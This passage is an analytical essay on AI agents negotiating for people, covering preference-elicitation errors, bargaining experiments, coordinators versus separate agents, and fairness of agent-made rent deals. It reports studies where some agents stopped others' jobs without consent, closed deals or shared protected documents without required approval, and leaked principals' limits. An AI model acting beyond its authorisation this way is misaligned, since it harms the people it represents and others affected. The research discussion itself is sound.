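Every bargaining rule assumes that the utilities it uses are those of the people who will live with the result. Project Swap tested how well agents meet this assumption. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books so researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's.

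The two rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it still leaves plenty of room for bad trades. The agents traded well on the information they had, and the company found that the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their principals.

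A mistake of this kind can leave someone below their fallback without anyone noticing during the talks. Suppose A would rate A's own book at 5 and B's at 4, but A's agent thinks A would rate B's book at 8. The agent accepts a swap and records a gain of 3, while A loses 1. In Project Deal, one person's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

A coordinator that added up everyone's utilities would need the same information about people's preferences as bargaining agents do, and could make the same mistakes. Poor knowledge of preferences is therefore a problem for delegation in general, and isn't a reason to prefer aggregation to bargaining. Interviewing people for longer should help with both.

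### Agents that agree too easily

In human experiments, people with low fallbacks often refused to accept less than the other side, even when refusing cost them money. AI agents may be more willing to accept less. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to play in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They then repeated the same games with AI agents.

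In the medium-difficulty version, the people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain and the AI agents 62 percent. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but others rejected them more often. Agents running on GPT-4o made cautious proposals that gave a lot to the other side, and the other agents usually accepted. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may bargain differently.

Liang and Xu found that newer models also agreed readily, reaching a deal in 98.9 percent of negotiations. They also cite an experiment by Kirshner and co-authors in which agents agreed more readily than people did, which made the outcomes more efficient but potentially more unequal. This could matter for people in a weak position. If B's agent accepts any offer better than nothing, A's agent has no reason to offer more than the minimum, and B loses the protection that human stubbornness sometimes provides.

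In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable models agreed to contracts that left one side worse off than no deal in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the most capable ones. Some people also accept less than their fallbacks, as Navarro and Veszteg found, but often because they want an equal split. An agent that signs a loss-making contract by mistake gives its principal no such benefit. An automatic profit check before signing would prevent these mistakes.

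### The missing test of fallbacks

None of these findings shows how strongly agents respond to a better fallback, the feature of bargaining that critics find most unfair. Many experiments fix the fallbacks. For example, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives both sides zero if they don't agree, and compares prices with the Nash solution, which is halfway between the seller's value for the car and the buyer's.

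In a sale like this, the seller keeps the car if the talks fail. The seller's value for the car is therefore a kind of fallback, and a higher value should raise the price. But the agents have only partial information, so a change in price could reflect what one agent leads the other to believe as well as any real difference in fallbacks.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tests AI negotiators in six scenarios that vary each side's fallback and the time pressure it is under. Time pressure affects patience, which in turn affects bargaining weight. When fallbacks and time pressure change together, it is hard to tell how much of a change in price comes from the fallback.

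A cleaner experiment would give two copies of the same model, A and B, the same instructions and $100 to divide, then raise only A's fallback from $0 to $36. Researchers could compare A's share with the $68 that the Nash solution predicts when utility is proportional to money, and with the $57 to $61 that Anbarci and Feltovich's first experiment suggests for people.

Delegation would increase the advantage of having a good fallback if AI agents followed the Nash solution more closely than people do, and reduce it if they tended to split the money equally. In the second case, people with good fallbacks would have a reason to look for agents that bargain harder.

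### One coordinator or an agent for each person

People who share a resource could also let a single coordinator serve them all instead of each having their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in four simulated settings, using several recent models.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The budget is always too small for everyone; in one scenario, four researchers want 288 million tokens but have only 100 million. The experimenters gave each job a value based on its importance, and scored each run by the total value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible total.

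With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64 percent of the best total. Teams of separate agents reached 30 percent when they could send each other messages and 7 percent when they couldn't. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent.

That is a large advantage for the coordinator, but the score mainly measures group performance. It is a weighted sum, much like Harsanyi's, with weights that the experimenters chose, and it doesn't show whether any particular researcher got a fair share. A plan that abandoned one person's jobs would score well if the tokens went to more valuable jobs.

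Much of the gap also came from agents that failed to coordinate. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger teams that used more tokens on jobs that never finished also tended to score lower. Little in bargaining theory applies to agents that never make an offer. Outcomes this wasteful would fail both Nash's efficiency axiom and a utilitarian test.

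The setting also lacked the veto that protects people in a bargain, because any agent could shrink or stop another person's jobs. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did it about 0.6 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This is a small example of the objection that maximising a total can sacrifice one person.

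Paliskara and colleagues did include one measure of how evenly people fared. If x₁ to xₙ are the results that n people achieve, Jain's index is

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

With four people, the index runs from 0.25, when only one of them achieves anything, to 1, when all do equally well. Results of 80, 80, 20 and 20 percent give an index of 0.74. Opus 5 spread its results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. But four people who each achieve 10 percent also get a perfect score, and the index doesn't account for whose jobs were more urgent. It measures equality, which is not the goal under some standards of fairness.

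In three of the settings, separate agents did better than the coordinator once the researchers found a suitable fix. The table shows Opus 5's results as percentages of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a token budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 people |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
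| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

On the token budget task, teams did better with a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value. Each person kept their own agent, but the lead decided whose work came first, so the team was again relying on aggregation. With 16 people, teams with a lead still did worse than the coordinator. When the task was merging code, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one if they knew the priority order.

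The clinic's agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call were enough to put the team ahead, without a central judge.

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators met the request about twice as often as teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but that agent often finished before reading it. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs met the request, compared with 45.5 percent when they reran them without the block.

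An unread message is a software fault and doesn't make bargaining unfair. The improved results don't prove that separate agents are better either, because the teams had extra guidance and the coordinator was scored without it. A coordinator with the same guidance might have regained its lead.

### Mediation compared with a formula

A study by Uchoa and co-authors (2026) comes closer to comparing negotiation with social choice. It compared mediation by a language model with a numerical rule for combining preferences. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) reports that mediation could favour marginalised groups, while the numerical rule tended to produce the highest overall utility. The preferences were artificial five-point ratings that the researchers generated from descriptions of people with a stake in education.

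For example, suppose nine students rate a timetable 5 and a tenth, who cares for a parent in the evenings, rates it 1. All ten rate an alternative 4. A rule that adds up ratings selects the first timetable, 46 to 40. The ratings show how strongly the tenth student objects but not why, so a mediator who reads the student's explanation may recommend the alternative.

Maximin would also choose the alternative, without any mediator. Uchoa and co-authors tested only one aggregation rule, and Forster and colleagues point to evidence that different voting rules give very different results. The finding may therefore be due more to that rule than to aggregation in general. Forster and colleagues also warn that discussions between AI agents can favour whichever agent speaks first or argues most fluently. A mediator that relies on such discussions could favour the people with the most persuasive agents.

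Mediation of this kind isn't bargaining in Nash's sense either. In a bargain, the tenth student would need something to withhold from the other nine. Here the student's influence comes from having a good reason, and a mediator could give that reason just as much weight if the student had no power to refuse the timetable.

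## Whether bargains between AI agents are legitimate

Better software could fix many of the faults in these experiments, such as weak negotiators, misread preferences and unopened messages, but it would not settle what an agreement between agents can justify, or to whom. For example, a landlord may be entitled to collect the rent that a tenant's agent accepted, even if the rent is unfair and the neighbours have good reason to object to the lease.

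### A rent agreed by two good agents

Suppose two AI agents negotiate the monthly rent for a flat, one for the landlord and one for the tenant. Both are loyal, equally able and fully informed. They agree on the midpoint between the lowest rent the landlord would accept and the highest the tenant would pay, which is the Nash solution when utility is proportional to money.

The tenant values the flat at $1,500 a month. The tenant's next-best flat is worth $100 more to the tenant than it costs, so the tenant would pay at most $1,400 for this one. Someone else has offered the landlord $1,300. The agents therefore agree on $1,350. Without the $1,300 offer, the landlord would accept as little as $900.

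| Alternatives | Landlord's minimum | Tenant's maximum | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord has a $1,300 offer, tenant has another flat | $1,300 | $1,400 | $1,350 |
| Landlord has no other offer, tenant has another flat | $900 | $1,400 | $1,150 |
| Landlord has a $1,300 offer, tenant has no other flat | $1,300 | $1,500 | $1,400 |

The flat, the tenant's liking for it and the agents' skill are the same in every row, yet the rent varies by $250.

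These figures treat the alternatives as fallbacks. If each side could take its alternative only by walking out, and a deadlock left the flat empty, the outside-option principle would give rents of $1,300, $1,200 and $1,300. The tenant's other flat would make no difference, but the rival offer would still raise the rent by $100.

A vote would make the rent depend on which side has more voters instead of on these alternatives. If tenants outnumber landlords and everyone votes in their own financial interest, the rent falls to $900, the lowest at which the landlord would still let the flat. If landlords were the majority, they could vote for $1,400 or more. To maximise total utility, someone must first judge how much a dollar matters to each side. If it matters equally to both, every rent produces the same total.

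### The case for letting agents settle it

At $1,350, the tenant and the landlord are each $50 a month better off than with their next-best choice. Each chose an agent and asked it to find a deal, and nobody imposed the terms. This gives them both a reason to honour the lease that they would not have if strangers had voted on it.

By making bargaining easier, AI agents could also include people who now have little chance to negotiate. *The Coasean Singularity?* points out that someone who buys a home once a decade negotiates with people who trade every day. An agent that draws on millions of transactions could give an occasional buyer the bargaining power of a frequent one. People also settle early because haggling takes time. An agent mainly uses computing power, so it could begin negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead.

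Krier extends this argument to conflicts that people rarely negotiate. If a factory wants to emit more pollution in a poor neighbourhood, one resident has little influence, but the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. This would give far more people a say than private lobbying does.

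But easier bargaining helps both sides. An agent that finds the tenant a second flat lowers the rent by $50, while one that brings the landlord a rival offer raises it by $200. *The Coasean Singularity?* describes a similar problem in hiring, where employers are flooded with applications because applying has become so easy. Each applicant gains by applying for more jobs, but together they make it harder for employers to choose well.

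### What an equilibrium shows

An outcome is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This makes the outcome stable, but it is weak evidence that anyone should accept it as fair.

Suppose both agents must name a rent at the same time, and they make a deal only if the landlord's figure is no higher than the tenant's. If both name $1,310, a landlord who asks for more loses the deal and gets $1,300 elsewhere, and a tenant who offers less loses it too. The same is true if both name $1,390. Every rent between $1,300 and $1,400 is an equilibrium, so we can't use equilibrium to decide which one is right.

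An equilibrium can be bad for nearly everyone on one side of a market. If every landlord's agent charges $200 to read an application, a tenant's agent that refuses to pay gets no flat. Each tenant's agent therefore does best by paying, although tenants would all be better off if they could refuse together.

A better test of legitimacy would be whether the principals really authorised the deal, had acceptable alternatives and were represented by comparable agents, and whether other people affected by it had a say.

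### Real authorisation

A landlord can hold a tenant to a deal made by the tenant's AI agent only if the tenant gave the agent power to make it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* emphasises that agents in Project Deal closed sales without checking in after the initial brief interviews. Such an interview may give an agent enough authority to sell an old bicycle, but it is not enough for a year's lease.

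American agency law already sets duties for human agents. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns five of them (loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence) into a test for AI negotiators. The agents negotiate over matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. Each has a mandate that states which terms it may accept alone, which need the principal's approval, and what limit it must never cross. Our tenant's agent, for example, might accept any rent up to $1,300, ask about rents between $1,300 and $1,400, and refuse anything higher. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightens the limit during the talks.

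Across 17 models with downloadable weights, 48 percent of agreements breached at least one duty. The rate for individual models ranged from 18 to 96 percent. A simple rule-based agent chose the correct outcome without a serious breach in 92 percent of cases, so the task was feasible. However, Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and stronger systems may do much better.

Depending on the model, agents made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations, and revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent. An agent that reveals the limit serves its principal badly, but it may still have the authority to sign. When Liu added a sentence revealing the limit to the rule-based agent's messages, its principal lost the entire gain, because the simulated opponent then offered the limit and refused to move. If our tenant's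 agent said that it could not go above $1,400, a similar opponent would raise the rent from $1,350 to $1,400. Liu notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to exploit such information.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms on how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. One idea is for users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company is also reportedly considering how often an agent should check with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, says Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models. Anthropic declined to comment.

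A signature is useful evidence of consent, but a vague mandate could cover almost anything. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultant's briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that a permission state what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when its authority ends. The service should ask the person again before doing anything unusual or irreversible, then send a receipt so the person can challenge or undo the result. A few days to cancel a lease would protect a tenant better than a longer form that goes unread.

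### Acceptable alternatives

Consent justifies less when refusing would be disastrous. Two tenants with no other flat both pay $1,400, though one could otherwise stay in a comfortable room at a parent's house and the other would spend the night on the street. The agents' calculation is the same in both cases, but the second tenant has a much stronger complaint.

Krier's example of a poor farmer resembles Sen's case of the starving workers. The farmer needs cash immediately and so sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. Even a perfect agent might not get the farmer a better price.

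A more workable version of this condition is that people should be able to refuse without losing something basic, such as shelter or medical care. Very few contracts would qualify if everyone had to have a good alternative. Where people can't safely refuse, cancelling the contract may make things worse. A tenant with nowhere else to go especially needs the lease and would gain nothing if a court refused to enforce it. The tenant's complaint is about the price and the lack of alternatives, and a court or government can address both without cancelling the lease.

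### Comparable representation

Suppose the landlord's agent negotiates better and wins 70 percent of the gains instead of half. With a rival offer of $1,300, the two sides have $100 to divide, so the rent rises by $20, from $1,350 to $1,370. Without that offer they have $500 to divide, and the rent rises by $100, from $1,150 to $1,250. A weak agent therefore costs its principal more when the range of acceptable deals is wide. Competition narrows that range, but in this case it also raises the rent.

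Krier expects the gap between agents to shrink as the technology gets cheaper, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is weak because a negotiating agent, unlike a phone, may work less well for you if your neighbour has a better one. *The Coasean Singularity?* considers a market in which companies offer a limited free agent and a full-featured paid one. If extra computing power improves an agent's results, richer people could also buy more of it for an important negotiation.

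For people who could not afford an agent, Krier suggests vouchers or publicly funded agents, similar to public defenders. The vouchers would be generous for matters such as health care and democratic decisions, but not for parking disputes. Richer people could still add their own money to buy a better agent.

An agent's ownership matters as well as its quality. *The Coasean Singularity?* calls an agent that a platform lends to its users a "bowling-shoe" agent, and warns that it may steer them toward the platform's interests. If a rental website supplied the tenant's agent, the tenant could not be sure whose interests it served. Wenger (2026) argues in *The Right to be Represented by an Agent* that people should have a right to send their own agent, and says that Amazon has already blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta. Such a right would let tenants choose their own agents, but it would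 not ensure that they could afford good ones.

Licensing could set a minimum standard for AI agents. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare these agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client. Brokers and financial advisers also have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest AI agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients.

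Even equally good agents that follow the same fair rule may fail to agree. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that this can happen when two agents have orders to divide the gains equally, because each applies the rule to its own estimate of what the deal is worth. Suppose the landlord's agent doesn't know about the tenant's other flat and thinks the tenant would pay $1,500. It then calculates a fair rent of $1,400, while the tenant's agent calculates $1,350. If neither may accept less than half of the gains it has calculated, the deal fails even though both sides could have profited.

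Xie finds that verification helps only if it covers the fact in dispute. Proof of the other flat's rent and quality might resolve this disagreement, but proof that the landlord's agent follows an equal-split rule would not.

### A voice for people outside the deal

Now suppose the tenant values playing the drums at night at $100 a month, and the landlord agrees to allow it for an extra $50. Each gains $50, but the noise costs a neighbour $150. The agents have served their principals well, but they have left the three people $50 a month worse off overall.

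If the neighbour's agent took part, the drumming would stop. If the neighbour had a right to quiet, they could refuse, and if the tenant had a right to make noise, the neighbour would pay between $100 and $150 for silence.

Some people affected by a deal will have no agent, such as a neighbour who doesn't want one or a future resident who can't appoint one. The deal gives these people no reason to accept its effects, even if it is fair to those who made it.

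Giving everyone affected a veto would go too far. The person who offered $1,300 loses the flat when our tenant signs, but nobody thinks that person should be able to block the lease. People with a veto may also hold out for an excessive price. For a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner near a site, Krier proposes that the owners form a club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, the software combines the figures into a single offer, and every owner gets the same price. Krier argues that an owner who exaggerated would then only risk losing the deal.

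The owner whose figure sets the price can gain by exaggerating it. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. If all must agree and all get the same amount, the price is $30,000 each. If the third owner claims to need $40,000 and the developer is willing to pay $120,000 in total, every owner gets an extra $10,000. Krier suggests taxing people on the values they claim, which would discourage exaggeration. But the tax would also fall on someone who honestly puts a very high value on a quiet home.

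### Social choice rules inside AI models

Instead of letting agents bargain, people could have a shared AI system settle their conflicts by a rule that combines everyone's preferences. The training of ordinary language models already involves something similar. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

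*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens when the people comparing responses disagree. Under ideal conditions, with complete data and no limits on the scores, the standard training method ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, so a response scores well if people often prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over those that some people love and others hate.

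The method also makes the result depend on how many versions of an answer the system includes. Suppose 100 people judge whether a landlord should cut the rent of a tenant who has lost a job. Sixty prefer "keep the rent" and 40 prefer "cut the rent", so the first answer wins. Adding a reworded version of "cut the rent" can change the result, even if everyone likes it slightly less than the original.

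| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rent | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Cut the rent | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Cut the rent, reworded | 0 | 40 | 40 |

"Cut the rent" now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the rent. This weakness is realistic because language models produce many rewordings of the same answer. Developers often keep only the majority's choice in each comparison, which would restore the original winner here but would also count a 51 to 49 majority the same as a 99 to 1 majority.

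Another problem is that the electorate is a small sample of raters who compare the responses, and they have no authority from the landlords and tenants whom the model may later affect.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, would make the rule explicit. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. If θₙ contains person n's weights, and ψ records how the system's decisions change those features on average, that person's welfare is

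Uₙ = θₙ · ψ.

This makes it possible to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. For example, a system might repeatedly decide whether to cut a rent and whether to speed up repairs. The tenant gains 3 units from a rent cut and the landlord loses 2, while each gains 1 from quicker repairs. Always doing both gives the largest total. Compared with a coin toss on each question, the tenant then gains 2 units and the landlord loses 0.5. If nobody may do worse than with the coin tosses, the system can still always speed up repairs but can cut the rent only 75 percent of the time. The tenant then gains 1.25 units and the landlord loses nothing.

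Wojtowicz and colleagues use the coin toss as their baseline, and it matters as much as a fallback does in bargaining. A landlord who could refuse every rent cut would do better than with a coin toss, and would regard the 75 percent rule as harmful. Choosing the coin toss as a neutral starting point already takes away the landlord's power to refuse.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also examine rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. One is a random dictatorship, in which the system draws one person at random and follows that person's wishes. The result still depends on who is in the draw. If the rent must be between $1,300 and $1,400, an equal chance for the landlord and the tenant gives an average of $1,350, the same as the bargain. If the draw includes nine tenants for every landlord, the average falls to $1,310.

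### Simulating an ideal bargain

An AI system could also try to work out what people would agree to if they had the time and information to bargain properly. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that systems approximate such agreements with a range of methods. A familiar rule is often good enough, while an unusual case with high stakes may justify simulating a whole negotiation. In their formal version, the system chooses the method m that maximises

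E[∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)].

The first term, as in the Nash solution, is the product of everyone's gains under xₘ, the arrangement the method selects. The second term is the cost of using the method, and E is the expected value.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that AI agents might face, such as whether to open an absent colleague's protected file without permission. Models that followed rules did well on ordinary cases but poorly when breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Simulated bargaining was almost always correct but needed the most computation, and letting the model choose between the two gave results in between. However, the researchers used their own theory to write the correct answers, so the test shows that models can apply the theory but not that the people in these cases would have agreed.

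The formula measures gains from a "non-cooperative baseline", so the answer depends on what the simulation assumes would happen without cooperation. If it uses the alternatives in the rent table, it recommends $1,350, $1,150 or $1,400, as the agents did. If it assumes that the flat would stay empty and the tenant would have nowhere to live, it recommends $1,200. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements based on deception, manipulation or coercion, which rules out some threats but leaves open whether poverty or a shortage of flats should count.

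The formula also loses an advantage of the Nash solution, which is that the outcome doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility numbers. Doubling one person's numbers doubles the product of gains but leaves the term for computation unchanged, so the system might choose a different method and therefore a different outcome.

A simulated agreement lacks real authorisation too. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where every neighbour has consented to a New Year's Eve party. An AI system that knew this could reasonably recommend an exception to the ban. But if it had only predicted their consent, a neighbour who would have refused could object that nobody had asked them.

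### Equal budgets for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest correcting the starting point instead. They adapt an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent would get the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data or priority for urgent tasks. If two agents wanted the same holiday accommodation, one could give way in return for currency to spend on something its user cared about more.

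Like the market with equal incomes, the auction is meant to leave nobody envious, a standard Dworkin called the envy test. It also prevents a rich user from outbidding everyone else, as long as nobody can buy extra currency with ordinary money.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not make the agents equal. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more from the same resources. Suppose two users each buy an hour of computing time, and one agent produces $80 worth of work with it while the other produces $40 worth. Neither user envies the other's purchase, because they bought the same thing, but one is still much better off. The envy test would detect this difference only if it compared the users' agents as well as their purchases.

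The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would need additional mechanisms to represent them. It doesn't change what people can do outside the auction either. A tenant with plenty of agent currency still has a weak position if only one flat is available and the currency can't pay for another.

### Bargaining within collective limits

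These weaknesses suggest a mixed system, in which a collectively chosen rule protects people's basic interests and forbids threats, and agents bargain over the rest. The rule could affect the rent in several ways without setting it.

Suppose the landlord's agent threatens to send a false reference that would make the tenant lose the other flat. The tenant would then have no alternative, and the rent would rise from $1,350 to $1,400. A ban on such threats would restore the original rent. Agents' messages leave records, so some threats should be easier to prove than threats made in a private conversation.

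A city could also improve tenants' alternatives. If it guaranteed a tenant with nowhere else to go a home with a surplus of $100, the agents would settle on $1,350 instead of $1,400. Taxpayers would have to fund the guarantee, but the landlord could still refuse and the agents could still adjust the terms to suit both sides.

A rent cap is cheaper for taxpayers. With a cap of $1,250, the landlord can't get $1,300 from the rival either. Whoever gets the flat pays less, but the landlord has to choose between two people offering the same rent. The landlord may choose based on their jobs or backgrounds, so the city would also need rules against discrimination. The landlord's agent might try to recover the lost rent through fees or slower repairs.

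Krier describes a similar set of nested layers: the law sets the outer limits, companies that provide agents add their own rules, and users direct their agents within both. Krier relies partly on competition to make providers serve users well, because users can leave an agent that serves them badly. Competition does much less for the other party to a bargain. A landlord dissatisfied with a considerate agent can switch to a ruthless one, and the tenant has no say in that choice. If companies such as Anthropic write the negotiation norms, they will decide how millions of people may treat one another in bargaining, under rules those people never voted on. Limits that protect the other party must therefore come from somewhere besides the provider's policy.

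Power is also a problem in the collective layer, where a majority of tenants could set the cap at $900. Constitutional limits can restrain them, but Krier notes a difficulty that the economist Daron Acemoglu has raised about bargains with a government. People with political power can't credibly promise not to misuse it later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would help deter abuses. They would help expose a secret favour to a developer but do little to stop a majority that openly wants a lower cap.

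Frequent changes to the rules would also discourage people from investing in homes. Krier would therefore keep basic property and contract law stable and leave matters such as parking and noise open to continual renegotiation. Rent fits neither group easily, because landlords need to predict it years ahead, while tenants may need relief quickly when a shortage drives it up.
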